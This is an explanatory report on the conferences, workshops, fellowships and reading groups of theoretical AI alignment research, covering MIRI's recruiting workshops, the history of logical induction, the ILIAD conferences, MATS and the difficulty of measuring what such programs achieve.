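# Conferences, Workshops and Training Programs in Theoretical AI Alignment

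## What are these gatherings, and why did theorists need them?

Theoretical AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that relies more on mathematics and philosophy than on experiments with existing models. Few people work on it, and many have no employer or university department in the subject. Conferences, workshops, fellowships and online groups therefore do much of what a department does in an older field. Newcomers find teachers there, and people who normally work alone can test an unfinished idea on someone who can follow it.

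AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Most current work is prosaic alignment, which studies present-day machine learning systems, usually by experiment. For instance, researchers train a language model in a new way and measure whether it misbehaves less. Theorists want results that would still hold for systems much more capable than the ones available for testing, so they look for definitions, proofs and impossibility results.

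### The strands of theoretical alignment

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study, for the sake of alignment, of what agents are and how they reason, decide and form concepts. Textbook models usually place an agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, would be smaller than that world, and might be able to rewrite its own code. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the study of such systems "embedded agency". He said the aim was deconfusion, meaning getting to the point where people can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense, rather than a blueprint for safe AI. He compared this to the history of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can handle because later mathematicians worked out the concepts.

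In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) used a question from this field, when one intelligence can trust another, to explain his research on "tiling agents". An AI system that modifies itself has to trust a successor that may be cleverer and whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. A tiling result states conditions under which a given property, such as a safety property, survives the modification.

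The other strands start from different mathematics. Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to neural networks. Many settings of a network's internal weights can fit the same training data equally well, and researchers ask which of them training will favour. Researchers in computational mechanics, which comes from physics, study what a system must remember of the past to predict the future as well as possible. Causal incentives researchers draw a diagram of what influences what in a task, then ask which variables an ideal agent would gain by controlling. For example, they might ask whether a recommendation system would gain by changing its users' opinions. In debate theory, which borrows from complexity theory, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and theorists look for rules under which the honest side wins. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the part of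 learning theorists as studying how a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in another setting.

A specialist in one of these areas may not be able to understand a paper in another. They became a single field partly because organisers put them on one programme. The first announcement of the ILIAD conference, ILIAD (2024), listed singular learning theory, agent foundations, causal incentives and computational mechanics together, and debate was on the list by 2026.

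Few people work on theoretical alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 1 to 10 people worked full-time on each of tiling agents, natural abstractions (the theory of how different minds come to share concepts) and heuristic explanations of neural networks. It estimated 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory covering both humans and AI systems, and more than 500 for adjusting the behaviour of existing models through training. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, but the theoretical groups would still be much smaller if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three.

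### How MIRI became the centre, and how it withdrew

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, first organised agent foundations as a research program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins had founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013, according to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024.

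A year later, the institute published its first agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). The challenges it named, as reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, were building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct mistakes in the first version. MIRI paid people to work on such problems and held workshops to find more people to do so. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

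MIRI withdrew in stages. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research, and in November 2018 Soares explained why the institute would no longer publish its work by default. In MIRI (2020), he conceded that the new line had "largely failed". The agent foundations team continued throughout, but MIRI did not try to expand it in 2021 and 2022. In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. In June, MIRI's newsletter (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

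Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in the time available. Their judgement was more about the speed of AI progress than about the research, which was praised in the same newsletter. It gave theorists no reason to stop if they expected more time or saw no better option. MIRI's leaders also considered keeping the team as a separately funded group under the institute's legal umbrella, but decided against it. By December 2024, MIRI still supported some alignment research but now focused on informing policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024).

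Demski wrote that summer that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into discussions about the team's future, and then into grant applications and a job search. He opened a page where readers could pay for his work by subscription. He thought secret research was considerably slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he hoped to hold more of his research calls in public. The team's payroll and shared office were gone, but he meant to go on with the same research, and Arb Research's review still lists him under both agent foundations and tiling agents at the end of 2025.

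### What a venue can do for them

Theoretical alignment needs new researchers, and finding them was hard even for MIRI. By Soares's account, the only recruits who reliably sped up its research before 2018 were a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician who also closely shared its taste in problems. A degree doesn't show that kind of fit, but a few days of working together at a whiteboard might. Geoffrey Irving (2025) of UK AISI looked more widely. He advertised an invitation-only alignment conference in London to users of the proof-checking language Lean, saying that the institute wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety.

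The people already in the field also need to stay in contact. MIRI's staff wrote in 2020 that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of productive conversations. They suspected that much of this came from a retreat's novelty and fixed end, though they offered no measurements, and they tried to build the same effect into their everyday workplace. A researcher with no workplace may get this kind of contact only through a retreat or a weekly call.

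Theorists then have to turn their discussions into finished work that outsiders can read and criticise. ILIAD's organisers argued in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that abstract, long-term alignment research has no good venue among academic journals and conferences, so much of it stays on internet forums or in private discussion. Without papers, theorists also struggle to reach the experimenters who might use their results. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind addressed that problem in a talk listed in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

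One event can rarely do all of this well. A meeting full of newcomers spends hours on introductions that the regulars do not need, and a deadline for papers takes time away from open-ended conversation.

### Five kinds of venue

A research workshop brings a few dozen specialists together for talks and small-group discussion. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* announces one at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, from the organisation Iliad, announces another of about the same size. An unconference is a larger meeting whose participants propose and lead most of the sessions. The 2026 announcement for ILIAD, Iliad's yearly conference, describes one.

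In a mentored fellowship, an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer full time for several months. The largest in AI safety is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program. Applicants first choose broad research areas, such as theory. Those who pass the first stage then apply to "streams", which are groups of one or more mentors and the fellows who work on the mentors' agenda. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants and streams rank each other, and a matching process uses the rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer.

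A project camp is part-time and mostly online. AI Safety Camp invites people with some research experience to propose a project and pick their own team (invitation to project leads, 2025), then opens the accepted projects to applicants (call for team members, 2025). A reading group needs the least organisation. People agree on a text and a regular time, then discuss the text, usually by video call.

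| Venue | Example | Length | Size | Selection | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshop | Agent Foundations 2025 | 5 days | 30–40 people | Application | Free, with meals; own travel and lodging |
| Unconference | ILIAD 2026 | 5 days | 150–200 people planned | Application | Free ticket; help with travel and lodging according to need |
| Mentored fellowship | MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full time | About 120 fellows (summer 2026) | Two-stage application, then matching | None; $19,200 stipend, plus housing and travel |
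| Project camp | AI Safety Camp 11, 2026 | 3 months, about 10 hours a week | 27 projects, each with a small team | Project leads choose their teams | No travel; a working day or so each week |
| Reading group | Various | Regular calls, for weeks or years | A handful of people upward | Often none | Time only |

AI Safety Camp's number of projects and weekly hours come from the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's listing. The venues differ in working time more than the table suggests. Five days of meetings take perhaps 40 hours, the camp about 150, and the fellowship 480. Even a free workshop in Pittsburgh can be expensive for an independent researcher who has to pay for a flight and a hotel, and after 2024 more of its intended participants were independent.

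### Why results are hard to measure

In this report, a *lasting collaboration* is joint work that two or more people are still producing at least a year after the event said to have started it. A paper that two participants finish the following spring and never follow up does not qualify. The *counterfactual effect* of a program is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. A workshop can have no counterfactual effect on a ten-year partnership that began there if the two people would soon have met on a forum anyway.

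The most obvious obstacle is small numbers. If a certain kind of workshop starts two lasting collaborations on average, and these arise independently, then by chance alone (a Poisson distribution with mean 2) about one workshop in seven would produce none and about one in seven would produce four or more. An organiser who changed the format after a bad year and saw four collaborations the next year would have learned almost nothing about whether the new format was better.

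Participants also select themselves, and organisers then select among them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (MATS, 2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, or about 18 applicants per place. In its call for the next cohort, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That is a good outcome, but it does not show how much of it the program caused. If 60% of the same people would have found such work anyway, the program added 15 percentage points; if 20% would have, it added 55. The same caution applies to the start-ups that MATS credited to its alumni in an earlier call for applicants, including Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory.

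Organisers could get a better estimate by comparing the last applicants admitted with the first ones turned away, or by using a lottery to admit applicants near the cutoff. A fellowship with thousands of applicants could do either, but a workshop for 35 people has too few borderline applicants for the comparison to mean much. Its organisers can still ask participants what they would have done if they hadn't attended. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the answers are guesses, and participants often give them to the organisers who hosted them.

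Theoretical work is also slow. The tiling problem was part of MIRI's 2014 agenda. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to its original version while working on something else, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Demski was still looking for tiling results in 2024. A count of publications one year after any workshop on the subject would have missed nearly all of this. Failure is also hard to interpret. When Soares gave up on the 2017 line of research after three years, he could not tell whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame.

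The value of these gatherings is hard to judge even in hindsight. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked why a rational funder should choose the institute over other organisations, and hoped for concrete answers. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and pointed to its influence on how people in AI discuss agency. That influence may well be real, but it is hard to trace to a team, and harder still to trace to a week-long gathering that some of its members attended.

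## How did MIRI's workshops find mathematicians before 2020?

MIRI recruited mathematicians in stages. Someone curious about AI alignment could join a local group, attend a research workshop in Berkeley, spend two or three weeks at a summer program, and then take a job at MIRI. MIRI added these stages at different times, starting with the research workshops in 2012, and few people went through all of them in order.

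### Local groups

In May 2014, MIRI began to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who wanted to organise their own workshops, under the name MIRIx (MIRI, 2014). A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI's papers together, scribbling on a whiteboard and going out to dinner, or it could spend several days on one research problem. MIRI would reimburse the organiser, and in some cases a MIRI researcher would visit the first meeting, or join by video call, to give tutorials.

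MIRI was open about the recruiting purpose. Besides wanting more people to think about AI safety, it hoped to "identify more researchers to invite to the primary MIRI workshops" and to "identify researchers we'd like to hire". It eventually listed 15 groups, in cities including Los Angeles, Oxford, Zagreb and Kagoshima, Japan. The list gives contacts but no membership figures, so it is hard to know how many met regularly. MIRI had discontinued the program by 2024.

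### Research workshops

A promising member of a local group might then get an invitation to one of MIRI's main workshops. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 of them between November 2012 and July 2018, all in Berkeley except one in Oxford.

| Series | Dates | Workshops | Length of each | People at each, with MIRI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Probability, and Reflection, 1st to 7th | November 2012 – May 2014 | 7 | 7–22 days | 4–13 |
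| Introductory workshops | May – August 2015 | 6 | 3 days | 9–11 |
| Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification | April 2016 | 1 | 3 days | 8 |
| Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI | May – June 2016 | 4 | 1–2 days | About 15 on an average day |
| Logic, Probability, and Reflection, 8th and 9th | August and November 2016 | 2 | 3 days | 9 and 13 |
| Machine Learning and AI Safety | August 2016 – April 2017 | 4 | 2–3 days | 8–17 |
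| Agent Foundations and AI Safety | March 2017 | 1 | 2 days | 11 |
| Approaches in AI Alignment | November 2017 and July 2018 | 2 | 2–3 days | 10 and 13 |

The first workshop had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. They spent eight days on the "Löbian obstacle", an early form of the tiling problem. Suppose an AI system takes only actions it can prove to be safe, and is able to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving the successor, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. The AI system therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, even if the successor is safe.

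The next few workshops drew more academics. In July 2013, eight people, including Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, met for a week and worked partly on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their main result was a limit on methods that learn from examples, as scientists do. Such a method can become certain of every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any single number. The participants proved that it can also end up giving probability zero to true statements of the form "for every number n there is a number m such that...", which is the form of the twin prime conjecture.

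By May 2014 MIRI was inviting only veterans to this series, so in the summer of 2015 it ran six introductory workshops for newcomers, each on one topic from its technical agenda. On 1 July, when four of the six were over, MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute had awarded the research program $250,000 over three years for workshops and research time. Four MIRI researchers attended all six workshops, and 40 visitors attended one each. Thirty-five of the visitors do not appear on any earlier participant list. Ten of the 40 came back to a workshop in 2016 or 2017. The true number may be higher, because MIRI named only participants' institutions for the four colloquium workshops of 2016.

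MIRI held that colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It lasted 22 days and brought in more than 50 people from 25 institutions, many of them from machine learning rather than mathematics. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that some new collaborations formed, but that attendees thought more structure would have helped. MIRI planned to go back to shorter, more focused events. Four of the nine workshops that followed were for people with a background in machine learning.

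The workshops were closely tied to hiring. In March 2014, MIRI (2014) announced that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares had joined. Fallenstein had attended four workshops. Soares had attended one, in December 2013, after working through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses to prepare. MIRI named five more researchers in an August 2015 update on its growing team, and named Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat in a later announcement. Each of the nine is listed as a participant in a workshop held before they joined full time.

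The workshops may not have discovered all nine. Andrew Critch, one of the five named in 2015, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques and worked closely with MIRI. Jessica Taylor had been working with MIRI in her spare time for many months. In cases like these, a workshop may have helped both sides decide, but MIRI would have known about the person anyway.

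### The summer program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI ran with CFAR from 2015, was longer and included more teaching. The 2016 program lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates and start-up founders to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. They then worked together on research topics for three days, much as they would at a workshop. The last three days were for forecasting practice, planning and one-on-one conversations with MIRI researchers.

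MIRI said its main aim was to teach mathematical intuitions and problem-solving skills, but it also counted hires. It reported that the 2015 program had produced one full-time and two part-time researchers. That is a high number if the program was about as large as the one in 2016, though the full-time researcher was probably Scott Garrabrant, who was already a MIRI contractor when the program began.

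MIRI (2018) reported that applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. The 2018 program, renamed the AI Summer Fellows Program, ran from June 27 to July 14 and was more mathematical than the one before. MIRI's six summer interns also took part. At the end, participants wrote many blog posts, on subjects such as why an agent that learns from human behaviour may fail to learn human values. MIRI judged that this program had been better than earlier ones at "seeding ongoing collaborations", but it published that judgement within two months of the program's end, too early to know which collaborations would last.

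The program returned to its old name in 2019 and ran for two weeks in August. By then MIRI also ran a separate series of workshops for computer scientists, and MIRI (2019) described the summer program as aimed more at mathematicians. MIRI was considering a shorter format for the summer program in 2020.

### From a local meetup to logical induction

Scott Garrabrant described how he came to MIRI in unusual detail in a dated history of his best-known result. The result concerns how to assign probabilities to facts that could be calculated but haven't been. For example, a very distant digit of π is already fixed, so a perfect reasoner would be certain of it. A person or computer that has not calculated the digit has to guess, and a probability of 1 in 10 for each possible digit looks sensible. Textbook probability theory gives no rule for this case because it assumes that a reasoner already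 sees every logical consequence of what it knows.

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant (2018) recounts that he wrote his first post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in June 2013, while he was a mathematics student at UCLA. Around that time he thought of a way to assign probabilities to unproved statements, by starting with rough values and repeatedly correcting any set of them that should add up to one but did not. In December he described the idea to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem, and he had a better proposal. Garrabrant calls this very lucky. Demski already knew MIRI from the July 2013 workshop, while Garrabrant had not yet contacted the institute, even to apply for a workshop.

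In April 2014 the two set up their own local workshop, which Garrabrant (2014) announced on LessWrong in *Southern California FAI Workshop*. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI.) He first called it a "Mini-MIRI Workshop", but changed the name when a reader, Alex Mennen, pointed out that MIRI was not involved. MIRI ended up paying for dinner. Garrabrant later described the group as the first MIRIx, although MIRI did not announce that program until late May. Mennen later became the contact for the Los Angeles group and, in 2018, a MIRI summer intern.

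Nine people came to the first meeting and worked from ten until five. Garrabrant's *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* (2014) describes an idea that excited them. They treated every assignment of probabilities as a point in space, where the consistent assignments form a flat surface, and proposed to correct an inconsistent assignment by moving it to the nearest point on that surface. According to one participant, the hosts kept discussing this approach for seven hours after the official end. Garrabrant soon found that it fails because the nearest point can include a negative probability. If three probabilities must add up to 1 and start at 1, 1 and 0, the nearest point is 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The meeting also produced an email list and a plan to meet every month.

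That August, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to talk with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. The two had already given up on Garrabrant's original proposal, because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability it gave to B. During the visit the group discussed how to give probability 1/10 to a distant digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant set his local group a more general problem, the "Benford test". The Ackermann function grows so fast that computing its values soon becomes hopeless, but about 30% of them should start with the digit 1. An algorithm with limited computing time passes the test if the probability it gives to a value starting with 1 settles at the exact figure, log₁₀ 2, as the values get larger.

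The group failed at this for about six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he thought it was ugly. He asked MIRI for a summer job so he could turn it into a paper, and became a contractor instead. He attended his first MIRI workshop after that, in May. He doesn't credit the workshop with any mathematical step, but it set aside time for writing blog posts, and posting regularly became a large part of how he stayed motivated.

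At the summer program in July, Garrabrant took what he calls the first noticeable step towards combining the Benford test with a second requirement, that the probabilities eventually become consistent with one another. He defined an intermediate goal, and a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's proposal met it. Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December. In February 2016, while walking to work, he noticed that both requirements were special cases of a single condition about gambling. Taylor suggested a technical fix at the office, and the two had the core of the proof that day.

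The condition treats an algorithm's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the algorithm posts prices between $0 and $1. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, buy and sell shares based on these prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept charging 50 cents for shares in statements like "this distant digit of π is 0", a trader could get rich by repeatedly selling them, so the price has to move towards 10 cents.

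In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can do this. The proof depends on Taylor's suggestion to allow only traders whose orders change continuously as prices change. For any such trader and any one statement, either there is a price at which the trader does not trade, or the trader still buys at $1 or sells at $0, which cannot make money. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. The algorithm combines the traders into one and sets its prices accordingly.

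Of these meetings, Garrabrant's conversation with Demski at the meetup seems the most important, and MIRI had not organised that meetup. The visit in August 2014 led to the Benford test, and the summer program led to a useful intermediate goal. The May workshop, the only one of MIRI's main research workshops that Garrabrant mentions, affected his working habits more than his mathematics. He was alone when he had the final insight, though having colleagues down the hall clearly sped up the proof. This account relies on his own recollection, and he says he is unsure about some of the early dates. He might have met Demski eventually anyway, since so few people were working on the problem.

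His case also shows how easily the same recruit can be credited to several programs. In its recap of 2016, MIRI counted a full-time researcher as a product of the 2015 summer program. But a September 2015 newsletter had credited the hiring of Garrabrant and Bárász to MIRI's fundraiser and summer workshop series. Garrabrant's own history suggests that an unofficial local group and his request for a summer job mattered at least as much.

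MIRI soon used the result to look for more mathematicians. In autumn 2016 it held a Thursday evening seminar for graduate students, with free dinner, at its office beside the UC Berkeley campus. MIRI (2016) said it hoped to find new collaborators and "identify potential future hires". Critch gave the first talk, on logical induction. Two weeks later Tsvi Benson-Tilsen led a session in which he and his coauthors on the paper took small groups through the proofs and open problems. Benson-Tilsen was then at UC Berkeley, and by November 2017 MIRI listed him as one of its researchers.

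### Workshops for computer scientists

After MIRI changed direction in 2017, it also needed programmers, and MIRI (2018) said that it was now recruiting from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists. It recruited them mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free workshops that it ran with CFAR from 2018. Each lasted four or five days and combined discussion of AI risk with CFAR's reasoning techniques and an introduction to the work of MIRI and other safety groups.

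MIRI held eight of these workshops in 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that one participant joined full time that year, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Anna Salamon of CFAR put attendance at about 15 per workshop, so there would have been roughly 120 participants and one immediate hire. Others joined safety groups elsewhere, which the organisers also counted as a success. MIRI held eight more workshops in 2019 and wrote that year that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops. It had added eight researchers in two years, short of its target of about ten.

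This was an expensive way to recruit. MIRI planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million, partly because of the workshops, a new office and about $170,000 for nine research interns. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019), a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a further $2.65 million over two years for MIRI's general support. MIRI's planned activities included the summer program and the computer scientist workshops.

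One participant, Arthur, published a long criticism of the format in *AIRCS Workshop*. He writes that he was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory when he applied to MIRI in 2019. He passed an online quiz and had two hour-long calls, in which he said he was not convinced MIRI's work mattered. MIRI then paid him to do a two-day programming task and invited him to a workshop before making a decision.

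His main complaint was that the workshop was also a job interview. In CFAR's exercises, participants worked on a real personal problem, and his was that he needed a salary. In group sessions called "circles", participants talked openly about what they were feeling, while people who might influence his application listened. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result. He left without knowing what a newcomer could do about alignment. He understood better why the staff thought the risk of catastrophe was high, but they had not convinced him. He put much of the disagreement down to his greater pessimism about whether researchers would make the breakthroughs needed to build AI that dangerous. MIRI turned him down a few days later.

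Several of the people involved replied. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who had handled the application, said Arthur had misunderstood some remarks, including what circles are for, but confirmed that the workshop had determined the outcome of the application. Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit, but thought it worth taking the chance because Arthur was so capable. At the workshop, he concluded that his guess had been right. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Salamon stressed that recruiting for MIRI was only one of the workshop's purposes, and said the organisers were still slowly adjusting the format.

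Arthur warned readers that the rejection had probably coloured his account, and he accepted that he had misremembered some conversations. One commenter thought the pressure had affected him more than most people at such events. Shlegeris's reply still supports the central complaint. Participants who want a job have a reason to hide their doubts, which makes a workshop less useful for honest discussion and for testing how someone thinks. Arthur admitted that he held back in this way, and did not ask the staff why MIRI wanted to hire developers, although he had come partly to find out.

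The process may also have been a poor fit for a logician. MIRI had found its early researchers by working on mathematical problems with them for days at a time. Arthur's trial was a programming task and a workshop where, by his account, most discussions stayed at a high level. Edward Kmett, a programmer at MIRI who had attended many of these workshops, wrote that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the time. The AIRCS workshops stopped during the pandemic and did not resume, mainly because MIRI had given up the research it was hiring for.

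## What happens at an ILIAD conference, and who attends?

Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the first ILIAD conference in June 2024. Applications closed on June 30, just as MIRI's agent foundations team was due to leave the institute. A typical MIRI research workshop had brought together about ten people to work on problems MIRI had chosen. ILIAD's organisers wanted more than 100 people from several branches of mathematics and physics, and planned to let them set much of the programme.

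All three conferences took place at Lighthaven, an event centre in Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong.

| Conference | Dates | Advertised size | Advertised format | Applications due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | August 28 – September 3, 2024 | 100+ | Topic tracks mixed with participants' own sessions | June 30 |
| ODYSSEY | August 25–29, 2025 | 100+ | Participants' own sessions, with featured talks on accepted papers | June 1 |
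| AENEID | August 3–7, 2026 | 150–200 | Participants' own sessions | July 1 |

The conferences are named after a sequence of ancient epics. ILIAD is not an acronym, although readers of the first announcement suggested several expansions, including "International League of Intelligent Agent Deconfusion".

### How the format works

The organisers of an unconference usually start with a grid of rooms and time slots and leave much of it empty. A participant who wants to present a partial proof, or have an unfamiliar subject explained, puts a title in an empty slot, and whoever is interested turns up. Several sessions run at once. If two people start an argument on Tuesday, they can book a room for Wednesday and invite others to join. This is rarely possible at an academic conference, because a committee chose the talks months earlier.

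In 2024, organised tracks ran alongside these sessions. ILIAD promised plenty of organised sessions for people who did not want to take charge of their own learning. Participants could follow every track, one or two of them, or none, so newcomers could spend the week in something like a short course and specialists were free to skip the timetable and talk to people in the garden.

The organisers named no track leaders when they announced the next two conferences, and described the programming simply as participant-led. ODYSSEY still had several tracks, according to its home page. It also had a new kind of fixed session, the featured talk. In *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025), the organisers invited papers for the conference's Proceedings and promised featured talks to authors whose papers passed a first review.

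### The 2024 tracks

Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a framework that the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered. Its basic idea is that two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. For example, a machine might print 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin, except that it always prints a 0 after a 1. To predict what it will print, an observer needs to remember only the last symbol, because earlier symbols don't change the odds. The process therefore has two causal states, one for each possible last symbol, and researchers can look for traces of such states inside a neural network that has learned to predict the sequence.

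Jesse Hoogland led the track on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning. In simplified form, the theory gives each way of fitting the data a score of about *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error per example, and *λ* measures how complex the solution is. The solution with the lowest score is the most probable. If one solution has a *λ* of 5, and another has a *λ* of 20 but an average error that is lower by 0.01, the simpler solution is more probable until the learner has seen about 14,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is. A safety test before the switch might therefore reveal little about the system's behaviour afterwards. However, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and developers train real networks by a different procedure, so researchers have to check how far the result applies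 to them.

Tom Everitt led the causal incentives track. In this group's diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can gain by controlling a variable only if arrows lead from the decision to that variable and from that variable to the agent's reward. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks meets this condition, because its choices affect its users' opinions, which affect what they click on. The designer could remove the incentive to change those opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

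Daniel Hermann led the agent foundations track, which drew on economics, decision theory, logic and game theory. John Wentworth, an independent researcher known for his work on natural abstractions, led the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", which covered the field's history and direction and how the other tracks related to one another.

### Why put these subjects together?

The organisers called the theme of the first conference "ecumenical" but said the goal was to find the "True Names" of AI alignment. A True Name is a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept when a powerful system optimises for it. Clicks, for example, are a poor definition of user satisfaction, because a system can increase them by getting people to click compulsively. If there is a good definition of "agent" or "goal", people from different fields might each have part of it.

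One of ILIAD's founders gave a more personal reason in a comment on *Research Reflections*, a post Abram Demski wrote after the 2025 conference. The founders had sensed that different lines of research had much more in common than most people assumed. For example, four groups that rarely read one another's papers could all study the same language model. Computational mechanics describes what an ideal predictor of text would need to keep track of. Singular learning theory helps explain which of many equally accurate networks training will produce. Someone in agent foundations could ask whether the resulting network has anything like goals, and someone in causal incentives could ask what it would gain by influencing its users.

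That is a good reason to hold a joint conference, but it does not show that the theories will fit together. Demski reported a sense of convergence among his colleagues in 2025, though he warned that others might not share his impression. He wrote that Steve Petersen had been excited at ILIAD about combining several theories of abstraction, including Petersen's own and one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. All of this is fairly close to agent foundations. One reader of Demski's post saw a wider connection, to Francis Rhys Ward's work on causal diagrams for several agents, but could not yet say what it amounted to. These accounts also come from people well disposed to ILIAD, since Demski had written papers for both conferences and the founder was pleased to hear that ILIAD had "felt productive".

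The format may work against the organisers' aim, because participants who can choose every session may spend five days with people they already understand. A specialist in singular learning theory finds it more immediately useful to talk to another specialist than to a logician who needs an hour of background. Wentworth's track gave people a reason to look beyond their own subject, and meals and shared rooms probably did too.

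The organisers added safety by debate and scalable oversight to the list of topics in 2025 and kept both in 2026. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Experimental researchers at the large AI companies also work on it, so sessions on the subject are closer to prosaic alignment than most of the 2024 tracks were.

### Who attends

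The organisers announced 11 speakers for 2024, including Crutchfield and four of the five track leaders. The other six were Scott Garrabrant, who until recently worked at MIRI; Vanessa Kosoy, who founded the learning-theoretic agenda; the mathematician Daniel Murfet; Adam Shai; Lucius Bushnaq; and Fernando Rosas. Former MIRI researchers were a small part of the advertised programme, although their subject had its own track.

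A copy of the ODYSSEY home page survives in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* (despite the title, the conference is about mathematics). It lists 14 confirmed attendees, six of whom were on the 2024 speaker list. Garrabrant and Crutchfield, whom the organisers had announced in April, would bring that number to eight. The core group therefore stayed fairly stable from one year to the next, which should make it easier for people to resume earlier conversations.

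The new names included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on theory; Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute; and Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming company Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. Only two of the 14, Murfet and DeDeo, are listed with a university. Six are listed with small research organisations or companies: two with Simplex, which applies computational mechanics to neural networks, and one each with Timaeus, ARC, Notadoctor.ai and the interpretability company Goodfire.

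The organisers probably picked these names to attract applicants, and the 14 people listed were at most about one in seven of those who came. The lists don't show how many of the rest were students, academics from other fields or people already working on alignment. Because the field needs new researchers, that breakdown would be more useful than the speakers' names.

### Selection and travel

Admission is by application. The ODYSSEY home page encouraged anyone interested in mathematical approaches to alignment to apply and listed no other criteria. In 2024 the organisers planned to review applications after the deadline but advised people not to wait.

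The organisers turned down one applicant who had promised to make citrus sodas for the conference and suggested running two sessions on the recipe, which needs several hours between steps. They explained that they had received many more applications than they had places and had to make "some tough choices", but gave no numbers. It is hard to judge the selection without knowing how many people applied and, especially, how the organisers compared a promising student with an established physicist.

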